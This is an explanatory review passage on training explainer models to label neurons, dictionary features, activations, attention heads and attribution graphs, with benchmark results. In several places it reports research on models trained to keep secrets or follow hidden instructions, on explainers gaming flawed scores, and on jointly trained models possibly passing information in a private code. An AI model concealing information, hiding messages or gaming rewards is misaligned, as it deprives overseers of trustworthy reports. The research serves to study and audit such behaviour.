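Most of the explainers described so far are general-purpose models that follow a prompt. Training a model for the job can make labels cheaper or better, and can also teach the model to use a feature's direction as evidence. The direction is a list of thousands of numbers, which a general-purpose model can't interpret, though it can read passages that activate the feature.

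Researchers train explainers in two ways. They can still give the explainer text that activates the component, and train it to write labels like those that scored best. Or they can insert an activation, or a feature's direction, into the explainer's own internal state and train it to describe what was inserted.

### Learning from the best-scoring labels

In 2024 the research organisation Transluce trained a text-reading explainer to label all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, trained the scorer as well:

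1. GPT-4o mini wrote many candidate labels for a sample of neurons, each from 10 to 20 of the neuron's strongest examples.
2. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict a neuron's activation at each token from a label. They used this scorer to rank candidates for new neurons, then trained a second scorer on the top-ranked labels.
3. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons. The researchers kept the candidate with the highest simulation score and trained GPT-4o mini to write labels like it.
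4. The trained explainer wrote 25 candidates for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones, and the scorer again picked the best.

Picking the best candidate matters because their scores vary so much. For one neuron, the scores of five candidates ranged from 0.01 for a label about technical information or official documentation to 0.86 for a list of word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB". With 50 candidates, the trained explainer reached a score that the untrained one would have needed about 150 to reach.

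Transluce's whole database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron, which covered 50 labels for each neuron and a score for each label. Writing the labels cost about $700 per million, compared with the $200 per million that Paulo and colleagues estimate for an ordinary pipeline, so training made only the scoring cheaper. The trained scorer tested a million labels on 25 passages each for about $230. At Paulo and colleagues' price for all-at-once simulation with Llama 3.1 70B, the same number of tests would cost about $9,000, even with shorter passages.

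To compare the labels with human ones, one of the researchers labelled 100 neurons from the same examples and could revise each label after seeing its score. The human labels scored 0.55 on average and the automatic ones 0.61. The explainer had an advantage because it had 25 attempts per neuron, while the researcher made about three.

### Asking a model about an inserted activation

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, need no training. Researchers take an activation from the subject model, insert it at a placeholder in a new prompt and ask the model to describe it. Paulo and colleagues mention work on self-explaining features, which does the same with an SAE feature. According to *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), the weakness of this approach is that the model has not been adapted to read the activations it receives. An activation from the middle of a network may mean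 little to the layers that process it at the placeholder.

LatentQA, also from 2024, trained one copy of a model to answer questions about another copy's activations. It gave the first copy instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded that copy's activations during a conversation. It then trained the second copy to answer questions about those activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

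Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of questions. They add each activation $v$ to the explainer's own state $h$ at the placeholder:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$, so activations from any source have a similar influence. This also discards the original length of $v$, so the explainer can use only its direction.

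They trained the explainer on about a million examples:

- 64,000 were LatentQA's questions about instructions.
- 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive.
- 600,000 asked for the tokens just before or after the activations, which requires no human labels.

Training took only 10 hours on one graphics processor for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

The hardest tests used models that hid information. In one, each of 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The explainer named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, a copy of Llama 3.3 70B followed hidden instructions, and the explainer recovered them 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method. On one of the three secret-keeping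 tasks, however, the explainer did worse, even with access to activations, than simply having the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is...".

Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the explainer often guesses wrong, and that they did not train it to express uncertainty. Its answers sound the same whether or not the activation contains the information.

### Explainers for feature directions

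These explainers describe the subject model's whole state at one or more tokens, which combines many features. *SAEVerbalizer* instead trains explainers for single features. It inserts a feature's decoder direction at the layer the dictionary comes from and trains only the later layers. The target labels come from Neuronpedia, after a language model has removed those that the activating examples do not support well.

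A judge model checked whether each new label agreed with Neuronpedia's label for the same feature. For an explainer based on Gemma 3 27B, agreement on unseen features rose from 1.6 percent without training to 36.4 percent with 1,500 training labels and 52.3 percent with 48,000. The model therefore needed training to explain a direction, but 1,500 labels were enough for most of the improvement.

A trained explainer can give a different label from Neuronpedia's and still be accurate, because Neuronpedia's labels can be wrong. In one case, the strongest activation is always on "forever". Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained explainer's is "forever". The explainer's label is more exact, but it counts against the explainer if the judge finds that the two labels differ.

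A decoder direction is also only indirect evidence of which inputs activate a feature, because it determines the feature's effect on the model. The explainer has to infer the inputs from that effect. The two are usually related, but for some features they are not.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by rewarding the explainer for labels when texts that fit them activate the feature. Training begins much as in *SAEVerbalizer*, with decoder directions and Neuronpedia labels. The explainer then writes several labels for each new feature, and another model writes texts to fit each label. The researchers run these texts through the subject model and score each label by the feature's highest activation.

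They use these scores to build pairs of labels. The preferred label is the one with the highest score, and the rejected label is, where possible, the best of the clearly lower-scoring ones, so that the explainer has to learn fine distinctions. Training on the pairs makes the explainer more likely to produce the preferred labels and less likely to produce the rejected ones. The improved explainer then writes new candidate labels for a second round.

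The baselines were an Activation Oracle and Neuronpedia labels by GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each cell gives the score of the trained explainer, then that of the best baseline, in percent:

| Subject model and layer | Generative accuracy | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, earlier layer | 46.1 / 40.0 | 77.3 / 77.0 | 71.0 / 63.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, later layer | 54.5 / 49.4 | 84.3 / 86.3 | 72.3 / 64.0 |
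| Llama 3.1 8B, earlier layer | 58.4 / 55.7 | 68.0 / 63.3 | 76.0 / 71.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, later layer | 52.3 / 49.7 | 77.7 / 77.3 | 77.0 / 75.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, earlier layer | 53.6 / 44.4 | 82.7 / 73.3 | 67.7 / 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, later layer | 26.6 / 18.8 | 51.0 / 46.7 | 38.3 / 40.0 |

Generative accuracy tests whether texts written from the label activate the feature. The other two tests come from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The GPT-4o mini labels used as training targets had a generative accuracy of 21.0 percent on the first row, so the explainer became much better than the labels it started from. Most of the gain came from the reward. In a Llama layer, the first round of preference training raised the input score by 20 points and the output score by 5.

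### Training without any labels

A method from Anthropic does without target labels and feature scores. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other has to reconstruct the activation from the description. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

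$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0.7 means that the error is 30 percent of what it would be if the second model always guessed the average.

This objective doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first train the describing model on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text that led up to each activation. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning then raises to 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions also become more useful for predicting facts about the text and the model's behaviour, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, accuracy rises from 83 to 86 percent.

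### When the explainer learns the score's defects

An explainer trained to raise a score may learn to exploit the score's flaws. Choi and colleagues point out that a trained scorer could learn links between wording and activations that make no sense to people, and then give higher scores to labels that use them. They rescored the human and automatic labels with an untrained Llama 3.1 70B, and the automatic labels still scored higher, at 0.38 to 0.34, so their advantage does not come only from quirks of the trained scorer. But changing the scorer can't reveal flaws in the test passages, which were mostly drawn from the neurons' strongest activations. Users of the database found "bible" neurons that were active on text with nothing biblical in it.

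Picking the best of 25 candidates also favours labels that fit the test passages by luck. On new passages, the chosen labels scored only 0.04 lower on average.

The reward that He and colleagues use has a more obvious flaw, because it counts only the highest activation among the texts. If a component responds to "don't stop", the overly broad label "the word stop" earns the full reward as long as one text happens to contain that phrase. A label that is too narrow can also earn the full reward.

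The reward may also favour labels packed with trigger words. One label names the Dart programming language, a library, a file, a class and two programming concepts. A text written from it activated the feature at 135.5, while the highest activation Neuronpedia had recorded was 80.6. He and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the explainer has surpassed the labels it was trained on. The explainer could equally have learned to produce extreme inputs that reveal little about how the feature behaves on ordinary text.

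Generative accuracy is too similar to the reward to settle this, and the input test also relies on generated text. The output test is more independent, and on it the trained explainer scored highest in five of the six layers. Its labels also distinguish features better. Unrelated features received similar labels 3.7 percent of the time, compared with 15.9 percent for Neuronpedia's default labels. A detection test with natural passages from the whole activation range would show whether the labels have become too narrow.

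Two models trained together could develop a private code, in which the describing model passes information through its choice of words or the order of its points, unrelated to the description's apparent meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning.

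The descriptions can still be false. For a text about Korean historical records, the describing model named a specific source that the text never mentions. Claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were correct more often than those that did not.

Researchers disagree about whether training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, while *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increased along with usefulness. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that results on all their tests improved early in training, but some auditing results later got worse. A rising FVE is therefore not enough reason to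 keep training.

Part of the problem is that reconstruction rewards a single best guess. For example, if an activation is a single number, one description might imply that −1 and 1 are equally likely. Another might imply a three-quarters chance of 0 and a one-eighth chance each of −2 and 2. The best guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so both descriptions earn the same reward even though they mean different things. Flow-NLA instead rewards a description for making the real activation probable. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, the method kept the gain in usefulness on three families of open models and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

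### Answers that do not depend on the activation's meaning

An explainer may produce its answers by text inversion, which means recovering the original passage from the activations and then answering as any reader of the passage could. These answers may be right, but they reveal nothing about what the subject model knows or has concluded. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason such explainers are hard to evaluate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on the tests they used to track training.

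The PersonaQA test checks whether an explainer can read facts from a model's activations when it can't guess them from the prompt. Researchers fine-tune a model on facts about invented people, shuffling the facts between people so that a name doesn't give them away. Ahmed Hassan, for instance, might come from Italy and like jollof rice. They then record the model's activations on a prompt that contains only a name. An earlier study found that LatentQA models did not do significantly better than chance on this test.

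When Karvonen and colleagues built their own version, training raised accuracy on open models from about 5 percent to about 14 percent. The explainer for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35 percent. These accuracies are low, but they show that some of the information came from the activations. The highest achievable accuracy is unclear, because the fine-tuned models could answer open questions about the facts more than 80 percent of the time but did barely better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

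Researchers can also test a description by editing it and observing how the subject model responds. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's state. This produced more odd answers than a random change of the same kind, which suggests that the description had captured something the model was using.

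A feature's direction contains no surrounding text for an explainer to recover, but the explainer could still default to labels that are common in its training data. In *SAEVerbalizer*, making the inserted direction 20 times weaker cut agreement with the reference labels from 52.3 to 18.9 percent, so the explainer's labels depend on the direction. Inserting the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" together produced "love of coffee". This is encouraging, though the researchers selected the example. A stricter control would compare each label with the reference label of a random other feature, to measure how much agreement generic wording can produce.

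### New layers, dictionaries and models

An explainer saves more work if researchers can reuse it across layers and models. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on activations from 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through the network. On classification questions, it worked about as well at 33 and 66 percent, where it had not been trained, but much worse at the start of the network. On the secret-keeping tasks, it did worse at 75 percent than at 50 percent, despite training at both, so good results on easy questions don't guarantee good results on harder ones at the same layer. The explainer did transfer from the original models to fine-tuned copies, which all the secret-keeping tests required.

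The explainer in *SAEVerbalizer* also worked on a second dictionary for the same layer, which it had not trained on, with 64.4 percent agreement on features chosen by the same standard as before. A new dictionary for that layer can therefore be explained without searching for text that activates its features. Later layers are harder to explain. With 12,000 training labels per layer, agreement fell from 48.1 percent in layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B to 24.5 percent in layer 53. This may be partly because fewer layers remain to turn the direction into words, but the layers also have different dictionaries.

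Before an explainer can be used on a different model, that model's activations must be translated into those of the model the explainer was built on. The researchers trained linear maps from smaller Gemma models to the 27B one, using both models' activations on the same text. The large explainer then scored slightly higher on the 1B model's features than an explainer trained on the 1B model (18.2 against 17.6 percent), but it did worse in the same comparison for the 4B model (32.8 against 37.6 percent).

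These models belong to one family and share a tokenizer, which makes the translation easier. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports a single explainer for Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen models that is competitive with strong explainers trained on their own subject model. But earlier work that Karvonen and colleagues cite found that models explain their own computations better than other models do. A copy of the subject model is still the safer starting point when accuracy matters more than the cost of training.

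## What labelling whole models has shown

When OpenAI labelled every neuron of GPT-2 XL in 2023, only 0.3 percent of the labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. OpenAI reported that most of the neurons with good scores were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting neurons well.

Scores fell in deeper layers. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores also dropped steeply as the subject model grew, which was discouraging because the larger models were the ones people most wanted to understand. OpenAI suggests that the two effects may be related, since the later layers may be what makes larger models hard to explain.

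OpenAI's team got higher scores when it labelled combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. In layer 10, the average score of the combinations it had optimised to be explainable was higher than the scores of about 98.5 percent of single neurons. Part of this gain comes from the method, because the team adjusted each combination to match the scorer's predictions. The model also may not use a combination that is easy to describe. Still, the result suggested that the neurons themselves were a large part of the reason for low scores, as did OpenAI's finding that models trained with different activation functions got better scores.

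### Dictionary features and neurons

Three later studies compare neurons with alternatives, each with its own test. Bricken and colleagues had Claude use a component's label to predict its activations and its effect on the output. To test the output predictions, they gave Claude the label and 100 tokens, 50 chosen from those the component promotes most and 50 at random, and asked which could plausibly come next. Paulo and colleagues used fuzzing and detection on dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small model whose neurons are meant to be interpretable without a dictionary, and scored those neurons with a form of detection.

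| Subject model | Components | Test | Rarely active components | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, all layers | Neurons | Simulation on strongest and random passages | Counted | 0.8 or more for 0.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, layer 10 | Neurons / optimised directions | Same, average | Not given | 0.147 / 0.718 |
| One-layer model | Neurons / 4,096 features | Telling promoted tokens from random ones, median | Dropped if under 20 examples | 0.53 / 0.74 |
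| Gemma 2 9B | Neurons / 16,000 features / 131,000 features | Detection on 100 activating passages of all strengths and 100 others, median | Left out | 0.59 / 0.70 / 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons / features of MLP outputs / features of the residual stream | Same | Left out | 0.53 / 0.79 / 0.83 |
| Five-layer story model | Neurons of an ordinary model with equal loss / of one with equal width / of the sparse model | Detection on 10 activating passages, mostly strong, and 10 others, average | Not given | 0.605 / 0.667 / 0.866 |

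Scores are comparable within a row, but not between most rows. For example, a score of 0.5 indicates a fairly strong correlation in simulation but is no better than random guessing in detection.

In each row that includes both, features score clearly higher than neurons. Paulo and colleagues found this even after adjusting their method in the neurons' favor. A neuron normally has some activation on a large share of tokens, so they counted it as active only where it was among the 32 most active neurons at that token. When they relaxed this to the top 256, the neurons' detection score fell slightly to 0.57 for Gemma and stayed at 0.53 for Llama.

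Paulo and colleagues' score of 0.53 makes Llama's neurons look almost impossible to describe, but they tested one description per neuron against activity of every strength. Choi and colleagues labelled neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, and their labels had an average simulation score of 0.61. They labelled each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and tested mostly on the strongest activations, so their result is compatible with Paulo and colleagues'. It shows that one side of a neuron's strong activity often has a good description.

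The features' advantage can also shrink when the test tokens are weighted differently. Bricken and colleagues had deliberately tested each feature on many passages where it is active. When they weighted the tokens to match ordinary text, many features' scores for predicting activations fell to nearly zero, while neurons' scores changed less. Their features are typically active on between one token in 1,000 and one in a million, so even at a low rate, false alarms far outnumber correct predictions. They consider this weighting a poor guide because it favours labels that mainly say what a feature is *not* active on. Their objection is reasonable when comparing components, but anyone who uses a label to search ordinary text will face those false alarms.

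The output test is perhaps better evidence than the activation test that features reflect the model. On the activation test, features from a copy of the model with shuffled weights had a higher median score than features from the real model, because so many of them responded to a single token. On the output test, the shuffled copy's features scored 0.5, no better than guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues looked more directly at why neurons do badly. They trained an ordinary MLP layer to imitate one of their sparse layers, so they knew which units the ordinary neurons had to represent. Each ordinary neuron ended up mixing about 150 sparse ones, too many for a short label to cover.

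### Larger dictionaries

For Gemma, the dictionary with 131,000 features scored slightly higher than the one with 16,000, probably because larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) in a dictionary of 512 features, three in one of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. One of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

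Text that activates a narrow feature is easy to tell from random text, which is all the detection test requires. It is harder to describe the feature exactly enough that text written from the label activates it, which is what clarity measures. This probably explains why both Puri and colleagues and Boggust and colleagues found lower clarity for larger dictionaries, while detection scores hardly changed in Boggust and colleagues' tests. Larger dictionaries are therefore more interpretable when measured by detection against random passages, but less interpretable when measured by clarity.

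Larger dictionaries also contain more features that are hardly ever active. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
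| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many features that researchers could label from examples. Some of the dead features may respond to something too rare to appear in the sample, though Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce the number of dead features.

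Features that are active only very rarely can be just as unhelpful. In the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, many features formed a separate cluster with extremely low activity, and almost none of these were interpretable. The researchers think the cluster comes from training the dictionary and does not reflect the model. Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model and reported, in a comment published with the paper, that more than half of his features were in such a cluster. On one input, 95 percent of the features in his cluster were active at once.

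### Layer, location and size of the subject model

Llama's residual-stream features scored 0.81 on fuzzing and 0.83 on detection, slightly higher than features of MLP outputs, which scored 0.79 on both. The middle half of the detection scores runs from 0.68 to 0.85 for the residual stream and from 0.64 to 0.85 for MLP outputs, so a feature's location does little to predict how good its label will be.

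Depth made little difference either, after the start of the network. In the 131,000-feature Gemma dictionaries, the earliest layers had the lowest scores, and scores then stayed roughly constant. There is a lot of variation inside a layer, however. Paulo and colleagues took an ordinary sentence about a woman and her "awesome opportunity" and looked at randomly chosen features that were strongly active on it. Two from the first layer have these labels (shortened), with their detection and fuzzing scores:

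- Adjectives describing a person's expertise, such as "experienced" and "skilled": 0.88 and 0.83.
- Proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts: 0.68 and 0.56.

The flat trend conflicts with OpenAI's finding that scores fall with depth, but the two studies covered different components and used different tests. The move from neurons to features can't fully account for the difference, because SASC, which scores labels by the response to generated text, gave lower scores in later layers even for dictionary features in the language model BERT. SASC builds its labels from short phrases, which probably suits early layers, where a feature often depends on a word or two. Detection is less strict, since the scorer only has to recognise the right kind of passage. Whether later layers are harder to explain therefore depends partly on how precise a label must be to score well.

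It is still unclear how the subject model's size affects the scores of dictionary features. Llama's features scored higher than Gemma's, but the two models are nearly the same size, and Llama had other advantages. Its dictionaries were probably larger (Paulo and colleagues give their size as 262,000 features in one place and 65,000 in another), and the researchers tested both models on the corpus they had used to train Llama's dictionaries.

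Templeton and colleagues show that a large commercial model has features with clear descriptions. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The strongest activations all fitted the descriptions closely, while weaker activations of the bridge feature included similar bridges and other monuments. But the researchers chose these four features because they were straightforward, so the ratings don't measure how common such features are.

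### Transcoders and sparse transformers

Korznikov and colleagues returned to an idea that Bricken and colleagues had tried and abandoned, which was to train a model whose neurons need no dictionary. They trained 35 small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In their main model, each of the five MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active pass on their output at each token. The layer's output is then a sum of at most eight known vectors, one per active neuron.

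These neurons had an average score of 0.866, with GPT-4o mini as both explainer and scorer. An ordinary model that predicts text equally well scored 0.605, and Korznikov and colleagues describe the difference as a 43 percent improvement. That percentage understates the difference because guessing gives 0.5, so the sparse neurons are 0.366 above chance and the ordinary ones 0.105. Making the ordinary model as wide as the sparse one raised its score only to 0.667, so most of the gain comes from limiting the number of active neurons.

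This seems to contradict earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who trained models whose neurons were usually active alone, found them still polysemantic, and concluded that the approach could not work. Children's stories contain fewer concepts than the general text they used, so there may be enough neurons for each concept to have its own. A detection test with ten activating passages can also miss a neuron's second meaning. However, Korznikov and colleagues inspected 20 random neurons at several strengths of activation and found a specific concept for each, such as verbs of planning, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. It is unknown whether the same would happen in a model trained on all kinds of text. The sparse model also needs eight times as many MLP neurons as the ordinary one to predict text equally well.

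The sparse model is useful even if nobody builds a large one, because researchers can use it to check whether a dictionary finds the right vectors. Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs with transcoders, similar networks that predict a layer's output from the layer's input instead of from the output itself. They gave both networks the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones, then found the closest learned vector to each true vector. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also scored higher at other levels of sparsity and with two other designs.

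Transcoders had an advantage here that they wouldn't have in most models, because this kind of transcoder has almost exactly the same structure as the sparse layer. Both select their most active neurons and add up those neurons' vectors, so the transcoder could in principle copy the layer. The SAE's result is more worrying, because its features pointed in noticeably different directions even though a clean set of vectors existed and the SAE was the right size. The experiment did not score labels for either kind of feature, so it doesn't show that transcoder features are easier to describe.

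### What "70 percent of features are interpretable" means

A claim like this has no fixed meaning. The 131,000-feature Gemma dictionary illustrates the problem, because Paulo and colleagues report the quartiles of its detection scores. The last column below assumes that the 30 percent of features that are active fewer than about 200 times count as failures:

| Detection score needed to pass | Share of tested features | Share of all features |
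|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 75% | 53% |
| 0.74 | 50% | 35% |
| 0.85 | 25% | 18% |

With a threshold slightly above 0.63, someone could truthfully say that 70 percent of the features they tested are interpretable. If the rare features count as failures, every other feature would have to pass to reach 70 percent.

The result also depends on the corpus. On the Pile, only 15 percent of features are that rare, so the share of all features that pass at 0.85 rises from 18 to 21 percent, although the share of tested features that pass stays the same. Changing the test has a larger effect. Using near misses instead of random passages would probably lower the scores, and using only strongly activating passages instead of a mixture would raise them. A percentage is informative only if it comes with the score, the threshold, the kind of test passages and the treatment of rare features.

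Even a well-defined percentage counts every feature equally, so it doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour the labels explain. Bricken and colleagues found that their largest dictionary preserved 94.5 percent of the benefit of the layer it replaced, but they measured this using the features' real activations. The direct test would replace those with activations that a scorer predicts from the labels, and measure how well the model still works. The team estimated that doing this for 100,000 features on one text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

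## Explaining attention heads, circuits and attribution graphs

An attention head moves information from some tokens to others, so its description must cover both which tokens it attends to and what it copies. Unlike a neuron or feature, it has no single activation for a scorer to predict. A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task, so explaining the circuit also means explaining how its components depend on each other.

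### What an attention head copies

At each token, an attention head uses a matrix, $W_{QK}$, to give a weight to every token so far. It takes the weighted average of those tokens' internal states, transforms it with a second matrix, $W_{VO}$, and adds the result to the current token's state.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, describe the transformation without running the model. They compute

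$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U,$$

where $E$ contains the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and $U$ the vectors that it uses to score possible next tokens. The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ measures how strongly the head promotes token $t$ when it draws on token $s$. If a head maps countries to capitals, the row for "France" should have a high value for "Paris".

The test for whether a head implements a relation like this uses a list of token pairs. It measures the share of pairs in which the second token's value is among the highest (usually the top 10) in the first token's row. A head counts as implementing the relation if that share is at least 15 percent.

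Removing heads tests whether the model uses them. Pythia 12B named the right capital 97 percent of the time with all its heads. This fell to 0 percent when Elhelo and Geva removed the heads that scored highest for this relation, but only to 95 percent when they removed the same number of random heads. Removing the highest-scoring heads hardly changed accuracy on unrelated tasks. However, they removed up to 150 heads at a time, so the result is weak evidence about any single head.

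A list of relations can't reveal an operation that nobody thought to include, so the researchers also asked GPT-4o to look for patterns. For each head, they gave it the 30 tokens that the head's matrix amplifies most, along with the five tokens that the matrix promotes most for each of those 30. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 percent of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One pattern was extending periods of time, from "day" to "month" and from "month" to "year". When people checked GPT-4o's answers, it was right about whether a pattern existed in 80 percent of cases.

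### Where a head looks

The matrix $M$ leaves out $W_{QK}$, so it can show that a head copies names but not which name in a sentence it copies. To find that out, researchers look at the head's attention weights on example prompts. They then use activation patching: they replace the head's output on one prompt with its output on another and measure how the answer changes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent on six published circuits, and the agent uses both methods. Attention weights on a few prompts can mislead, though. One head in Pythia-160M that earlier work had called a "previous-token head" gave the previous token the highest weight only 42 percent of the time in a broader sample of text.

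Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, combine where a head looks with what it copies. They calculate how much an earlier token $s$ contributes, through one head, to a feature's activation at token $t$:

$$\text{weight}(t \to s) \times \big(x_s W_{VO} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Here $x_s$ is the state at token $s$ and $f_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that the feature responds to. The explainer receives only the tokens that contributed strongly. This helps with a feature that is active on things the text has already mentioned, because the active word alone doesn't show that there was an earlier mention.

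### A benchmark with known circuits

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can explain a circuit once researchers have found it. They used 84 small transformers that others had trained to run known programs, in which a known component carries out each step. One of these models computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so for "c, x, a" it should output 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the results.

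The researchers gave each of the 163 components a short description and one of five roles. The three roles for MLP layers are detecting a property, transforming a single input and combining several signals. The two for attention heads are summarising several positions and moving content from one position to another.

Their agent, HyVE, works on one component at a time. It records activations, proposes a hypothesis, and writes and runs code for an intervention to test it. If the test fails, it proposes another hypothesis, up to three in all. For the MLP layer above, it found that the output for "x" was very different from the output for other letters. It then swapped the outputs for "x" and "c", and this changed the answer by nearly as much as its hypothesis predicted.

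Two language models judged the descriptions, and the researchers kept the lower score:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

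Giving every attention head and every MLP layer the most common role for its type would score 0.64, only slightly below Qwen's role score.

The task scores are also a poor guide to whether the agent understood the circuit. HyVE sees examples of inputs and outputs, which may be enough to work out the task, and it is instructed to trust the examples if they conflict with its account of the mechanism. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent that used the same Claude model. The two agents described the task correctly at the same rate, but Claude Code intervened on the circuit in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the model containing the circuit.

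HyVE's hypotheses usually followed from its observations, except with Qwen, but its tests were often too weak. One hypothesis was that an MLP layer detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens. To test this, HyVE proposed disrupting the layer on spam words and predicted that performance would drop, but that would happen whether or not earlier tokens mattered. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only about half of its code ran.

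The researchers also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama 3 8B uses, or appears to use, to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini often described a component as a cause of the answer when the component's output was merely correlated with it. Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark of small artificial circuits, so success there may not carry over to real models.

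### Turning an attribution graph into a diagram

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on one prompt. Each node is a feature or neuron at a particular token, and each link estimates how much one node contributed to another. For features of transcoders, Golimblevskaia and colleagues give the basic form of the link as

$$a\,(f_{\text{dec}} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}),$$

the earlier feature's activation $a$ multiplied by the match between the direction it writes and the direction the later feature responds to.

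Even for a short prompt, an attribution graph of Gemma 2 2B typically has 600 to 5,000 features, according to *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025). The paper cites an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one graph.

A made-up graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" shows what grouping does. Before grouping, it has seven labelled features:

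| Feature | Label | Links to |
|---|---|---|
| A | The city of Dallas | C (0.4), D (0.3) |
| B | Dallas newspapers and institutions | D (0.2) |
| C | Texas place names | E (0.3) |
| D | The state of Texas | E (0.2) |
| E | Say "Austin" | Output "Austin" (0.5) |
| F | Capital cities | G (0.4) |
| G | Say a capital city | Output "Austin" (0.3) |

Merging A with B and C with D, and adding up the links between them, gives a diagram that anyone can read:

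```
Dallas  --0.9-->  Texas          --0.5-->  say Austin  --0.5-->  "Austin"
capital --0.4-->  say a capital  --0.3-->  "Austin"
```

Birardi and Paulo's real graph for this prompt has 1,182 features. Their method puts 458 of them into eight groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "Say (Austin)", and leaves out the rest. These groups carry 53 percent of the influence that flows from the input to the output. A published version made by humans has 21 features in five groups, which carry 30 percent of the influence.

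To form the groups, they have a language model write four or five related prompts and record where each feature is most active. Fixed rules then assign each feature a role and a name. For example, one feature is active on "is" in the Dallas prompt and looks like a feature for that verb. In the other prompts it is active on "is", "the" or "as", but always just before "capital", so the rules name it "Say (capital)".

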